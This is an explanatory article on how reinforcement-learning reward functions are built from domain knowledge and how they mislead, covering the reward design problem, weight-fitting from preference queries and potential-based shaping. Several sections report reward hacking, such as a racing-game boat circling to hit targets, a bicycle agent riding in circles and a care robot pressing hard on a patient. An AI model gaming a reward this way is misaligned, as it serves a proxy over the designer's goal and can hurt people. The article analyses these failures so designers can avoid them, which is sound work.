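# Building reward functions from domain knowledge, and how rewards come to mislead

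## What a reward function is and how it differs from the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number, and the reward function is the rule, usually a short piece of code, that computes it. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for any other result. A program that steers a car might gain points for progress along the route and lose them for collisions. The program has to work out from these rewards which moves or turns of the wheel were right, because nobody tells it.

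Designers convey what they want mostly through the reward values, so engineers base those values on what they know about the field, such as what a safe trip looks like, which machines on a network matter most, or which test a piece of software has to pass. This is difficult to do well, and a reward can rise while the outcome the engineer cared about stays the same or gets worse.

### Agents, policies and returns

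The program that learns is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which is a full description of whatever matters for what happens next. The agent receives an observation, which may be the whole state or only part of it, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number, which can depend on the old state, the action and the new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one car trip, and a rollout is the record of one run under a given policy.

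The agent's aim is a high total over the episode, not a high reward on the next step. That total is the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent finishes its job, and finishing gives 10. An agent that finishes on the fourth step collects −1, −1, −1 and 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. An agent that needs one more step gets about 3.12, so the faster policy is better, as intended. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the four-step run has a return of −0.5, and an agent that can end the episode at once for a reward of zero would do better to quit. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the discount factor is part of the task specification,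 even though it looks like a technical setting.

Most policies and environments involve some chance, so one policy can produce many different returns. Learning algorithms therefore look for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G]$. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that nobody can observe $J$ directly. One can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns.

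The reward function and the discount factor together determine which policies are best in a given environment. The policy that training produces also depends on the learning algorithm, how long it runs and what the agent can observe. *MLREF* (2026), which describes a method for using language models to build reward functions from reusable modules, therefore overstates the role of the reward when it claims that the choice of reward function entirely determines the behaviour an agent learns.

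### The reward and the designer's score

A designer ultimately cares about what the trained policy does, not how much return the agent earned. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of methods that write and revise reward functions automatically, illustrates the difference with a robot arm. The goal is for the arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The training reward is the sum of three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and maintaining the hold. The score is the share of test episodes with a successful two-second hold. A policy that hovers next to the cube for the whole episode could collect a fair amount of reward for reaching and still score zero.

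The designer's goal is distinct from both the score $F$ that stands for it in tests and the reward $R$ that the agent maximises. Designers who cannot measure the goal directly have to train on something measurable instead, called a proxy reward. The score is also a stand-in, though usually a closer one, and it is most useful as an independent outcome measure, meaning one not computed from the training reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) describes the roles of score and reward as evaluation, in which one function judges the agent's behaviour, and guidance, in which another steers it. Conventional practice uses a single function for both.

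Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the separation into a formal problem. In the notation of later work, the reward design problem is to find

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\pi_R)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions and $\pi_R$ is the policy that the learning algorithm produces when it trains on $R$. In words: take a candidate, train an agent on it, score the resulting policy with $F$, and keep the candidate whose policy scores highest on average. The return that the policy earned under $R$ appears nowhere in the formula. (The 2009 version differs in one detail. It scores the agent's whole life, including the clumsy early part, over a range of environments, so a reward that speeds up learning gets credit for that as well.)

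Singh and colleagues tested whether a designer who wants $F$ should train the agent on $F$. Their simulated world was a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score went up by one for every time step on which it was not hungry, and eating kept hunger off for a single step. Drinking added nothing to the score, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step. A candidate reward function assigned one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The experiment compared 3,240 of these functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

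The obvious candidate, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one looked like this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most, because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. When it is also thirsty, its reward is 0.04 lower per step, although thirst doesn't affect the score. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward included some penalty for being thirsty as well as hungry, but the penalty helped only within a narrow range and worked best at 0.04. Other candidates kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but scored worse, because they rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agent ate too seldom.

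That thirst penalty encodes domain knowledge. In every version of this world, the agent must drink before it can eat, so the reward can include that fact. The location of the water changes between versions, so the agent has to learn it.

### Why the best reward can differ from the score

An agent that learned from the hunger-only reward for long enough would also discover that it has to drink, because the learning algorithm in the experiment is proven to converge on the best policy with unlimited training. But the agent had only 75,000 steps. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) generalised the point: a reward that differs from the goal helps because real agents have limits, and how it should differ depends on those limits.

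In their first experiment, Sorg and colleagues put an agent in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. The designer's score was the number of worms eaten. The agent planned a fixed number of steps ahead, called its horizon, and could need a horizon of up to eight to find the worm. With a shorter horizon, there were positions from which no plan reached a worm, so all actions looked equally good and the agent wandered at random. Sorg and colleagues added a second reward term, a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently from its current position, which made it search systematically. This helped agents with intermediate horizons a lot, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. The bonus made no difference at a horizon of zero, because that agent did not plan at all, or at horizons of eight and above, because training on the score alone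 was already optimal.

In a second experiment the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but could not see the worm until it stood on it. An agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate one about every 167. The best mixture of rewards for eating and novelty weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, and raised the rate to one every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate one about every 9 steps. Using the designer's own score as the reward therefore did far worse than random movement, while a reward made up mostly of something the designer did not care about reached about two thirds of the achievable rate. The researchers built these toy worlds to expose particular limits, so effects this large should not be expected elsewhere, but the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on the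 toy setting.

Bratman and colleagues show that if $F$ itself is among the candidates, the best candidate cannot do worse than $F$, which follows from the definition of a maximum. They also show that for an agent with no relevant limits, the best candidate does exactly as well as $F$. Neither result accounts for the computation used in the search. The designer has to train an agent with each candidate before scoring it, and a designer with limited computing time might have done better to use all of it for training with $F$.

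Knox and colleagues appear to give the opposite advice. Following the standard textbooks, they recommend that a reward specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them, and a thirst penalty or a novelty bonus plainly concerns how to achieve them. I think this dispute does not need to be settled, because in practice they recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping (extra reward for progress, meant to speed up learning) and reporting both totals. That fits the reward design problem well enough. Hints in the training reward are tolerable as long as the designer uses a separate measure of outcomes to check whether they helped, which is impossible with a single function that includes the hints.

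### Sparse and dense, generic and domain-specific

Two distinctions describe most reward functions. A sparse reward is non-zero in only a few kinds of situation, while a dense reward gives a signal at most steps. A domain-specific reward has terms, weights or conditions that encode knowledge of one field or task. A generic reward is usable across many tasks with little knowledge of any one. The distinctions are independent of each other, as the cube task shows:

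| | Generic | Domain-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 when the attempt succeeds, otherwise 0 | 1 for a successful hold, −1 if the grip is hard enough to damage the cube |
| Dense | At every step, a bonus for actions the arm has not tried recently from its current position | At every step, a sum of terms for closeness to the cube, height of the cube and steadiness of the hold |

The difference between generic and domain-specific rewards is a matter of degree. A success flag has the same form in every task, but someone has to write the test that sets it, and the test for the cube involves a height and a duration.

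*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off in how dense to make a reward: a completion flag may match the designer's intent closely but come up too rarely for the agent to learn from, while added terms and proxies make learning easier but may pull the policy towards something else. How often a reward is non-zero is also a poor guide to how much it helps. Many reward functions have the same optimal behaviour, and *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares how fast agents learn from them. Its experiments favoured a penalty on every step over a reward at the goal, but also showed that a reward that is non-zero in every state is good only if it is carefully designed.

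### When the number misleads

A misleading reward estimate is a reward or return that ranks or rates a policy differently from the designer's goal. The ratings can be wrong even when the ranking is right. For example, if a fault adds 100 points to every episode whatever the agent does, every policy's return is too high by the same amount, but training still finds the right policy. If the fault instead makes bad policies score higher than good ones, training will steer the agent toward the bad ones. Reward hacking, in which the agent raises the proxy reward without serving the goal, is a ranking error of this kind.

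If someone doubts that a policy with a high average reward is any good, they can check three separate things: whether the reward is the right quantity, whether the system measures it correctly, and whether the average over rollouts is a good estimate of the true average.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a reward that measured the wrong quantity. In a simulated care task, a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The benchmark's reward could be high while the robot was hurting the patient, so the result can be explained without a broken sensor or an unlucky sample. The policy scored poorly on a second reward in the same benchmark, which was meant to capture human preferences.

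A reward can also mislead because of faulty measurement. In the same study, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, judged from video whether policies had completed their tasks. Task success was a sensible thing to check, but some camera angles hid the outcome, and the fault was discovered only when people looked at the clips and rendered them again. Human raters have trouble with video too. Their completion ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores on a set of table-top manipulation tasks, but at only 0.26 on tasks with a simulated humanoid, where success can depend on things like forward speed that are hard to judge by eye. There were only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the study, and a low correlation does not show whether the raters or the benchmark went wrong.

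Knox and colleagues note that the mean return over sampled rollouts is an unbiased estimator of $J$, so its errors cancel out over many repetitions. This holds if the rollouts begin from the same mix of starting states that defines $J$; tests that start only from easy positions estimate a different quantity. An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test. Eight successful holds in ten episodes are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.49 to 0.94 (a 95% interval). More rollouts narrow that range, but they don't correct errors caused by measuring the wrong quantity or placing the camera badly.

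Selecting the policy with the best test score adds another error. Suppose a designer trains ten policies, each with a true success rate of 0.6, and tests each in ten episodes. The chance that at least one scores 0.8 or higher is about 84%. If the designer keeps the winner and reports its score, that score is too high, even though each of the ten estimates was individually unbiased. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes and reporting the new score removes this error.

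## Turning domain objectives into reward terms and weights

A designer who knows a field well still has to decide which quantities belong in the reward and how much weight each should get. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure for making these choices before any training, which people without expertise in reinforcement learning could follow. It starts with a description of the task in ordinary language and ends with a list of reward terms and their weights.

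### From objectives to measurable outcomes

The designer begins by listing everything people want from the task and asking why each item matters. Shi and Knox use the example of a car trip. Avoiding traffic and construction both matter because delays make the trip longer, so "minimise time" replaces them. Avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes are both ways of minimising cost, while driving safely and smoothly becomes minimising collisions and passenger discomfort. The designer keeps asking why until there is no more basic reason to find. Shi and Knox call the remaining items fundamental objectives. They took the idea from Ralph Keeney, who argued in a 1992 book on decision-making that people should work out what they value before they compare options.

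A reward is less brittle when it is based on the reason for a preference. A penalty for passing construction would steer a car away from the quickest route even when no work was under way, whereas a penalty for travel time would not. But there is no firm rule for when to stop asking for reasons. Time also matters for a reason, perhaps a meeting or a driver's wages, and as the designer keeps asking, the objective gets closer to what people want but harder to measure with sensors.

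The designer then looks for outcome variables, which are measurable stand-ins for the fundamental objectives. Time can be measured in seconds and cost in dollars. Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), and discomfort by a passenger satisfaction score. The collision measure is risky because a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian loses only about 5% of its speed in the impact, so hitting the pedestrian could register as milder than the emergency stop that would have avoided it.

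Shi and Knox offer remedies for poor measures. If an objective has no measurable stand-in, the designer can split it into more concrete parts. If a variable is unavailable during training, such as passenger survey results in a simulator, the designer can measure its causes instead. If an agent could game one measure, the designer can use several, chosen so that gaming them all would require doing roughly the right thing. This last remedy depends on the designer foreseeing how an agent could game the measures.

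Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, adds the practical requirement that each variable have a version for single time steps that sums to its value over the whole run. Trip time meets this requirement easily, since each second of travel adds one second to the total. Peak acceleration meets it only if the system remembers the highest value so far and penalizes the agent only when it exceeds that value.

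### Choosing terms on a causal graph

This process usually yields more variables than a designer wants in a reward, and some are expensive to measure. Shi and Knox draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and give each variable a cost. The designer marks the variables that the reward must account for. A variable is covered if the reward measures it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of its direct causes are covered. The task is to find the set of measurements with the lowest total cost that covers every marked variable.

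Here is a small graph for the car trip, with invented costs:

| Variable | Direct causes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Route length | none | 1 |
| Congestion | none | 6 |
| Harsh braking | none | 3 |
| Trip time | route length, congestion | 2 |
| Passenger satisfaction | trip time, harsh braking | 8 |

Suppose the designer marks trip time and passenger satisfaction. Measuring both directly costs 10. Measuring the three variables that have no causes also costs 10 and covers everything else. The cheapest option is to measure trip time and harsh braking, which together cost 5 and cover satisfaction because they are its only direct causes.

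With five variables, one can find this by inspection. For larger graphs, Shi and Knox prove that a set of measurements is a valid cover exactly when every path from a variable without causes to a marked variable passes through at least one member of the set. Finding the lowest-cost cover then becomes a well-known problem about flows. The graph can be treated as a network of pipes, with water entering at the variables that have no causes and leaving at the marked ones. Each variable is a stretch of pipe whose capacity equals its cost, and the connections between variables can carry any amount. The network above can carry at most 5 units, 2 through trip time and 3 through harsh braking. In 1956, Ford and Fulkerson published a theorem that the largest possible flow always equals the smallest total capacity one must shut off to stop the water. Shutting off trip time and harsh braking stops the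 water at a total cost of 5, so no cover has a lower cost. Standard algorithms solve such problems efficiently.

Designers often won't know all the costs or all the arrows in the graph. Shi and Knox suggest that these designers start with the marked variables and, if those exceed the budget, replace expensive ones with cheaper causes further up the graph. This can miss the cheapest solution, because two marked variables may share causes.

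### When a cause can stand in for its effect

The proof shows that the algorithm finds the minimum-cost cover, but not that covering a variable is as good as measuring it. The argument for that is weak. Shi and Knox reason that a downstream variable reflects the effects of its upstream causes, so measuring the causes can replace measuring the effect. But if satisfaction reflects both delay and braking, that is a better reason to measure satisfaction than to leave it out.

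For trip time and harsh braking to replace satisfaction, the graph has to include every cause of satisfaction that the agent can influence. If the agent can also annoy passengers by stopping far from the kerb, and the graph omits this, the reward will be the same wherever it stops. Omitting influences outside the agent's control does less harm, since they tend to average out in the same way for every policy. The reward also needs a form that can match how satisfaction depends on its causes. A fixed penalty per minute cannot match passengers who barely mind a ten-minute delay but are furious at a thirty-minute one. Finally, the relationship has to hold for the policies that training will produce, which may drive very differently from the people whose trips the designer studied.

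One of Shi and Knox's examples fails this test. They observe that trip time and collisions influence each other, but their graph cannot contain loops. They keep the arrow from trip time to collisions, because trip time can be measured first, and delete the reverse arrow. If the graph shows no other cause of collisions, the coverage rule implies that a reward based on trip time already accounts for them. Yet if one car drives steadily and another runs red lights and then sits in a queue, both can take 25 minutes, and they would receive the same reward. Only the weight on trip time can still be adjusted, and a weight that favours short trips also favours speeding.

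The designer could repair this graph by adding the missing causes, such as following distance and red-light violations. But these describe how to drive, and Knox advises against terms of that kind. Yet Shi and Knox look higher in the graph for extra shaping terms when the chosen ones give the agent too little to learn from. The same upstream variable can therefore be a convenient substitute for an outcome or a hint about method, and the graph doesn't show which. It seems safer to keep the most important outcomes in the reward even when they are hard to include, and to drop a lesser one only after checking, on rollouts from several very different policies, that its causes predict it.

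Shi and Knox did not train an agent with a reward built this way or test the procedure with users, so their claim that it reduces reward hacking and redundant terms is still a prediction.

### Fitting weights by comparing outcomes

Once the terms are fixed, Shi and Knox combine them in a linear reward, a sum of terms multiplied by weights:

$$R(x) = w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

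Here $x$ lists the totals for a whole run, such as minutes late and litres of fuel. People find it hard to name good weights but can often say which of two outcomes is better. If someone prefers outcome A to outcome B, the weights must satisfy

$$w \cdot (x_A - x_B) \ge 0$$

This inequality holds in half of the space of possible weights, so the answer rules out the other half. Further answers rule out more, leaving a shrinking wedge of candidates. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all the weights doesn't change any comparison.

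Take a delivery van with the reward $R = -a \times \text{minutes late} - b \times \text{litres of fuel}$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive. The ratio $a/b$ is the number of litres that the designer would burn to save one minute. Two queries narrow it down:

| Query | Option 1 | Option 2 | Designer prefers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 minutes late, 4 litres | on time, 6 litres | on time | $10a > 2b$, so $a/b > 0.2$ |
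| Second | 2 minutes late, 5 litres | on time, 6 litres | 2 minutes late | $b > 2a$, so $a/b < 0.5$ |

A minute is therefore worth between 0.2 and 0.5 litres. If we plot $a$ and $b$ on two axes, each ratio is a direction, and the possible directions initially span 90 degrees. The first answer removed 11 degrees and the second removed 63, leaving about 15. A good third query would be whether saving three minutes is worth one extra litre. That is a third of a litre per minute, which lies near the middle of the remaining range, so either answer would remove about half of it.

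Shi and Knox choose every query like this, through a central point of the remaining region. They make up the outcomes, so they don't need to find two recorded trips that differ in the right way. The number of queries grows slightly faster than the number of terms, but only logarithmically with the precision required. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had already chosen queries by how much of the space of weights each would remove. In a simulated driving task, their method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not select queries actively or did not make them up. Choosing queries carefully mainly saves effort, since *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that even random comparisons reduce the ambiguity exponentially.

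The width of the remaining region is worth reporting along with the final weights. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that a single well-placed answer can make the average of the surviving weights equal the true weights while leaving the learner very uncertain.

#### Wrong answers and answers that no weights fit

Shi and Knox's method never produces contradictory constraints, which they present as an advantage. Each query cuts through the remaining region, so some weights survive either answer. But this also means that a mistaken answer never shows up as a contradiction. Suppose the van's designer values a minute at 0.4 litres but slips on the third query and turns down the offer to save three minutes for a litre. The method now puts the value of a minute below 0.33 litres, and correct answers to later queries will push the estimate up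 towards 0.33 but never past it.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, one false answer permanently removes the true reward under strict cutting, which discards any candidate reward that disagrees with an answer. The paper's method instead collects answers in batches and counts how many each candidate agrees with. The designer sets an upper limit on the share of false answers in a batch, and a candidate survives if it disagrees with no more than that share. Each cut then removes less, so the designer must ask more questions.

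Such errors are likely because the most informative questions tend to be close calls. Once the van's ratio is known to lie between 0.3 and 0.4, every useful query offers two options the designer finds almost equally good. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared two ways of choosing queries, by the volume of possible weights they remove and by expected information gain. The volume-based queries drew more wrong answers and led to slower learning. Without an "about equal" option, comparing a trajectory with itself is even an ideal query under the volume-based criterion.

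Sometimes no linear weights fit the designer's answers, even when those answers are honest. If being 40 minutes late means missing a ferry, the van's designer might be willing to burn an extra 26 litres to avoid it. That implies each minute is worth at least 0.65 litres, which contradicts the earlier limit of 0.5. Shi and Knox's method would never reveal this, because its questions cover only ratios that are still possible. Adding a few questions whose answers are supposedly settled would be a quick check for both this problem and slips in answering. The fix is to change the terms, for example by adding one for missing the ferry, which keeps the reward linear in its weights.

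A designer also learns little about acceptable risk by comparing outcomes that are guaranteed to happen. Knox gives the example of a reward that assigns 10 to a successful drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash, which is the right order. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward favours it over staying parked, although most people would not choose it. If the designer would accept at most one crash per 100,000 drives, the reward for a crash has to be about −1,000,000. Finding that number requires asking about probabilities, because the answer to "is a crash worse than being late?" is the same for almost any weight.

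### Learning weights from imagined outcomes

In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill published tests of a related method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification). It also learns weights from made-up outcomes, which is useful where trial runs are slow or dangerous, but language models do most of the designer's work.

In stage one, a language model playing a stakeholder talks with another playing a facilitator. They propose objectives, discard those that the available observations cannot measure, and write code for the rest. They also estimate the range each term could cover in an episode. In stage two, EARS draws imagined trajectories from those ranges, each consisting only of term totals, with no record of individual steps. EARS pairs trajectories that differ in at most two terms, which should make them easier to compare, and asks about pairs on which the candidate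 rewards disagree. It then fits linear weights to the answers.

The tests covered pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for patients with diabetes, and a fleet of automated vehicles on a highway. Each domain had two target rewards, written by other researchers, which stood in for what the stakeholder wanted. The researchers scored each learned reward by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely two rewards agree in ranking the same trajectories. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

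In one set of tests, the answers to the queries came from the target reward, with some noise. After 2,000 answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic targets, 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin targets, and 0.90 on the simpler highway target. In the baselines, a language model wrote the reward function directly. It received either no description of what the stakeholder wanted, a description like one a careful stakeholder might write, or a very detailed one that another model had produced from the target's code.

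The detailed description stated the exchange rates between terms, yet it often made little difference. On the pandemic target that penalises tightening the rules when infections are low, the model scored close to zero both with the detailed description and with no description. On the insulin target based on health risk, it scored 0.21 with the detailed description and 0.16 with none, a difference well within the variation between runs. Descriptions did help on some targets. On the target based on the cost of insulin treatment, the model scored 0.79 with the realistic description and 0.84 with the detailed one, both above the 0.71 that EARS reached from noisy answers.

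In another set of tests, a language model read the description and answered EARS's queries in place of a person. This table compares the two uses of the same detailed description, averaged over three runs:

| Target reward | Model writes the reward | Model answers EARS's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for tightening rules when infections are low | near 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
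| Insulin, health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway, speed with safe gaps and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Highway, average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The largest gain came on the insulin target for health risk. On the more complicated highway target, both approaches failed, and EARS did worse than direct prompting with the realistic description. Where EARS does better, the comparisons may explain only part of the improvement, because stage one also changes the terms. When the researchers skipped that stage and used the raw observations as terms, the insulin scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. Many raw observations are unrelated to any objective, and EARS wasted queries on them.

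EARS also needed no more answers than either of two methods that learned from real trajectories, and far fewer than one of them. But both methods fitted neural networks, while EARS fitted a handful of weights, so its advantage may come partly from its simpler model.

These results are encouraging about ranking, but the researchers trained no policy on a learned reward. The trajectories used for scoring came from policies trained on the target reward, so they don't show what an agent would do when maximising the learned reward, which is where an error in the weights would do the most damage. The researchers also didn't have people answer the queries. They leave open whether people can judge imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible, and 2,000 questions is a lot to ask of a busy doctor.

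### Faults in the terms and weights

**Redundant terms.** If measuring harsh braking cost 20 instead of 3 in the car-trip graph, the lowest-cost cover would be trip time and passenger satisfaction. Each extra minute would then lower the reward twice, once directly and once by making passengers less satisfied. Shi and Knox's rule guarantees that the reward accounts for each marked variable at least once, but it doesn't prevent double counting. Fitted weights can correct for the overlap if the person judging the comparisons realises that the satisfaction score already reflects the delay. Made-up comparisons make this harder because they can pair a long delay with perfectly happy passengers.

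Each pair of weights determines how much of one thing is worth a given amount of another, and this trade-off depends on the units. Designers often rescale each term to run from 0 to 1 and then weight them equally, which hides the trade-off in the choice of ranges. If the van's lateness ranges from 0 to 60 minutes and its fuel use from 4 to 8 litres, equal weights make a minute of lateness worth about 0.07 litres of fuel, well below the 0.2 to 0.5 that the designer's answers implied. Extending the lateness range to 120 minutes would halve that value again, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

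Some published rewards contain stranger trade-offs. Knox lists the weights in a reward from the 2017 paper on CARLA, a driving simulator, which include 0.05 for each km/h of added speed and −0.000002 for collision damage. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as he describes it, a speed gain of 0.00004 km/h offsets the penalty for wrecking the car. The cost-based insulin target from the EARS tests assigns a cost of 0.32 to each unit of insulin and about 0.13 to each five-minute step with dangerously low blood sugar, so one unit of insulin counts as much as about twelve minutes of danger. That may be defensible as accounting, since this target deliberately counts only money and the patient's survival, but a doctor could easily read the formula without noticing the trade-off.

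Shi and Knox assume that every fundamental objective has a measurable stand-in, and suggest redefining any that lacks one. EARS discards objectives that the observations cannot measure. Either way, the finished reward contains no sign that anything is missing, and the agent can sacrifice whatever the designer left out. With a written list of the dropped objectives, whoever tests the policy would at least know what to look for. Knox thinks that where a reward cannot practically match what people want, researchers should identify the tasks for which nobody should use reinforcement learning.

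**Terms that prescribe a method** Knox describes an agent on a grid that should reach a goal cell as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step expresses that objective. A reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other step leads to the same best behaviour, but only while the designer is right about which steps lead towards the goal. If someone moves the goal without changing the reward code, −1 per step still works, but the other reward sends the agent to the old location. A penalty for leaving the centre of the lane has a similar weakness, because it also applies when a car moves over to give a cyclist room.

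## Guidance rewards and when they change what is learned

A bonus for getting closer to a goal, like the penalty for leaving the centre of the lane, is a reward term about method. Engineers add such bonuses when the agent would succeed too rarely to learn from a reward for success alone. Suppose a robot has to make 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time, and any mistake ends the attempt. Choosing at random, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. Until its first success, every attempt earns zero, so the robot has no basis for preferring one to another.

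How much this matters depends on how often random behaviour triggers the reward. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle"; Randløv, 1998) described an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle from a single signal, a penalty for falling over. An untrained agent falls all the time, so it receives this signal often. In one training run, none of the first 151 rides was longer than 7 metres, but the 40 agents learned to balance after about 500 falls on average. A reward for arriving at a place a kilometre away would have been useless to an untrained agent.

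Shaping is the usual remedy. The agent trains on $R + F$, the task reward plus a guidance term, and the designer judges the result by $R$ alone.

### Agents that went round in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted their agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They eventually succeeded, but the work is best known for an earlier failure. Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward for progress led the agent to ride in circles and collect the shaping reward instead of going to the goal.

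An agent can earn more reward by circling than by riding to the goal. Suppose it gets one point for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides the bicycle in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it moves about 40 metres closer on one half of each lap and back again on the other half, so each lap earns about 40 points. Before discounting, 25 laps earn about as much as riding a kilometre straight to the goal, and the agent can earn more by continuing to circle.

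OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the other well-known case. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course, and assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

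DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This description is helpful but incomplete because, unlike the bicycle, the boat had no separate reward for finishing. In OpenAI's account, the game's score was the whole reward. Fixing the shaping reward would therefore still have left the boat without a correct task reward.

### A guidance term that cancels out

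Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the guidance term and found a form that avoids them. The designer first chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns each state a number for how promising it looks. The potential might be based on distance to the goal or on how many subgoals the agent has reached. The guidance term for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

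$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The added reward is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. In a continuing task with $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, this reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, however bad the potential is as a guide.

To see why, add up the discounted guidance terms over the first few steps of a run:

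$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels with the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the second, and the same happens at every later state. This is called a telescoping sum. After $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

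As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose an agent starts in state A, far from the goal, and can only move from there to state B, next to the goal. From B it can finish, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or return to A. All other moves earn 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A naive guidance reward adds 0.5 for every move from A to B. A more careful one uses potentials of 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for the finished state. With these potentials, the agent gains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 when it moves to B and loses 0.5 when it leaves B, whether it finishes or returns to A.

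| What the agent does | Return from the task reward alone | With the naive bonus | With the potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at the first chance | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Goes round once, then finishes | 0.73 | 1.63 | 0.73 |
| Goes round forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

With the naive bonus, an agent gets the highest return by never finishing. The potential-based term adds 0.45 when the agent enters B and subtracts 0.5 one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.45, so the two cancel. The shaped returns equal the originals because A has a potential of 0. If A had a potential of 0.2, all three shaped returns would be 0.2 lower.

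The factor $\gamma$ in the formula is easy to leave out. Suppose the designer omits it, adding 0.5 to the reward for entering B and subtracting 0.5 for leaving. Each loop then has a discounted return of 0.05. This is harmless when the reward for finishing is 1, but if that reward is only 0.1, circling forever returns about 0.26, while finishing at once returns 0.14.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added term may make a suboptimal policy look best. Some other bonuses are harmless in particular cases. In the loop, a naive bonus below about 0.21 would leave finishing as the best choice, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit drops to about 0.02. To choose a small enough bonus, a designer has to know the loops in the environment, the discount factor and the size of the final reward, none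 of which the potential-based form requires.

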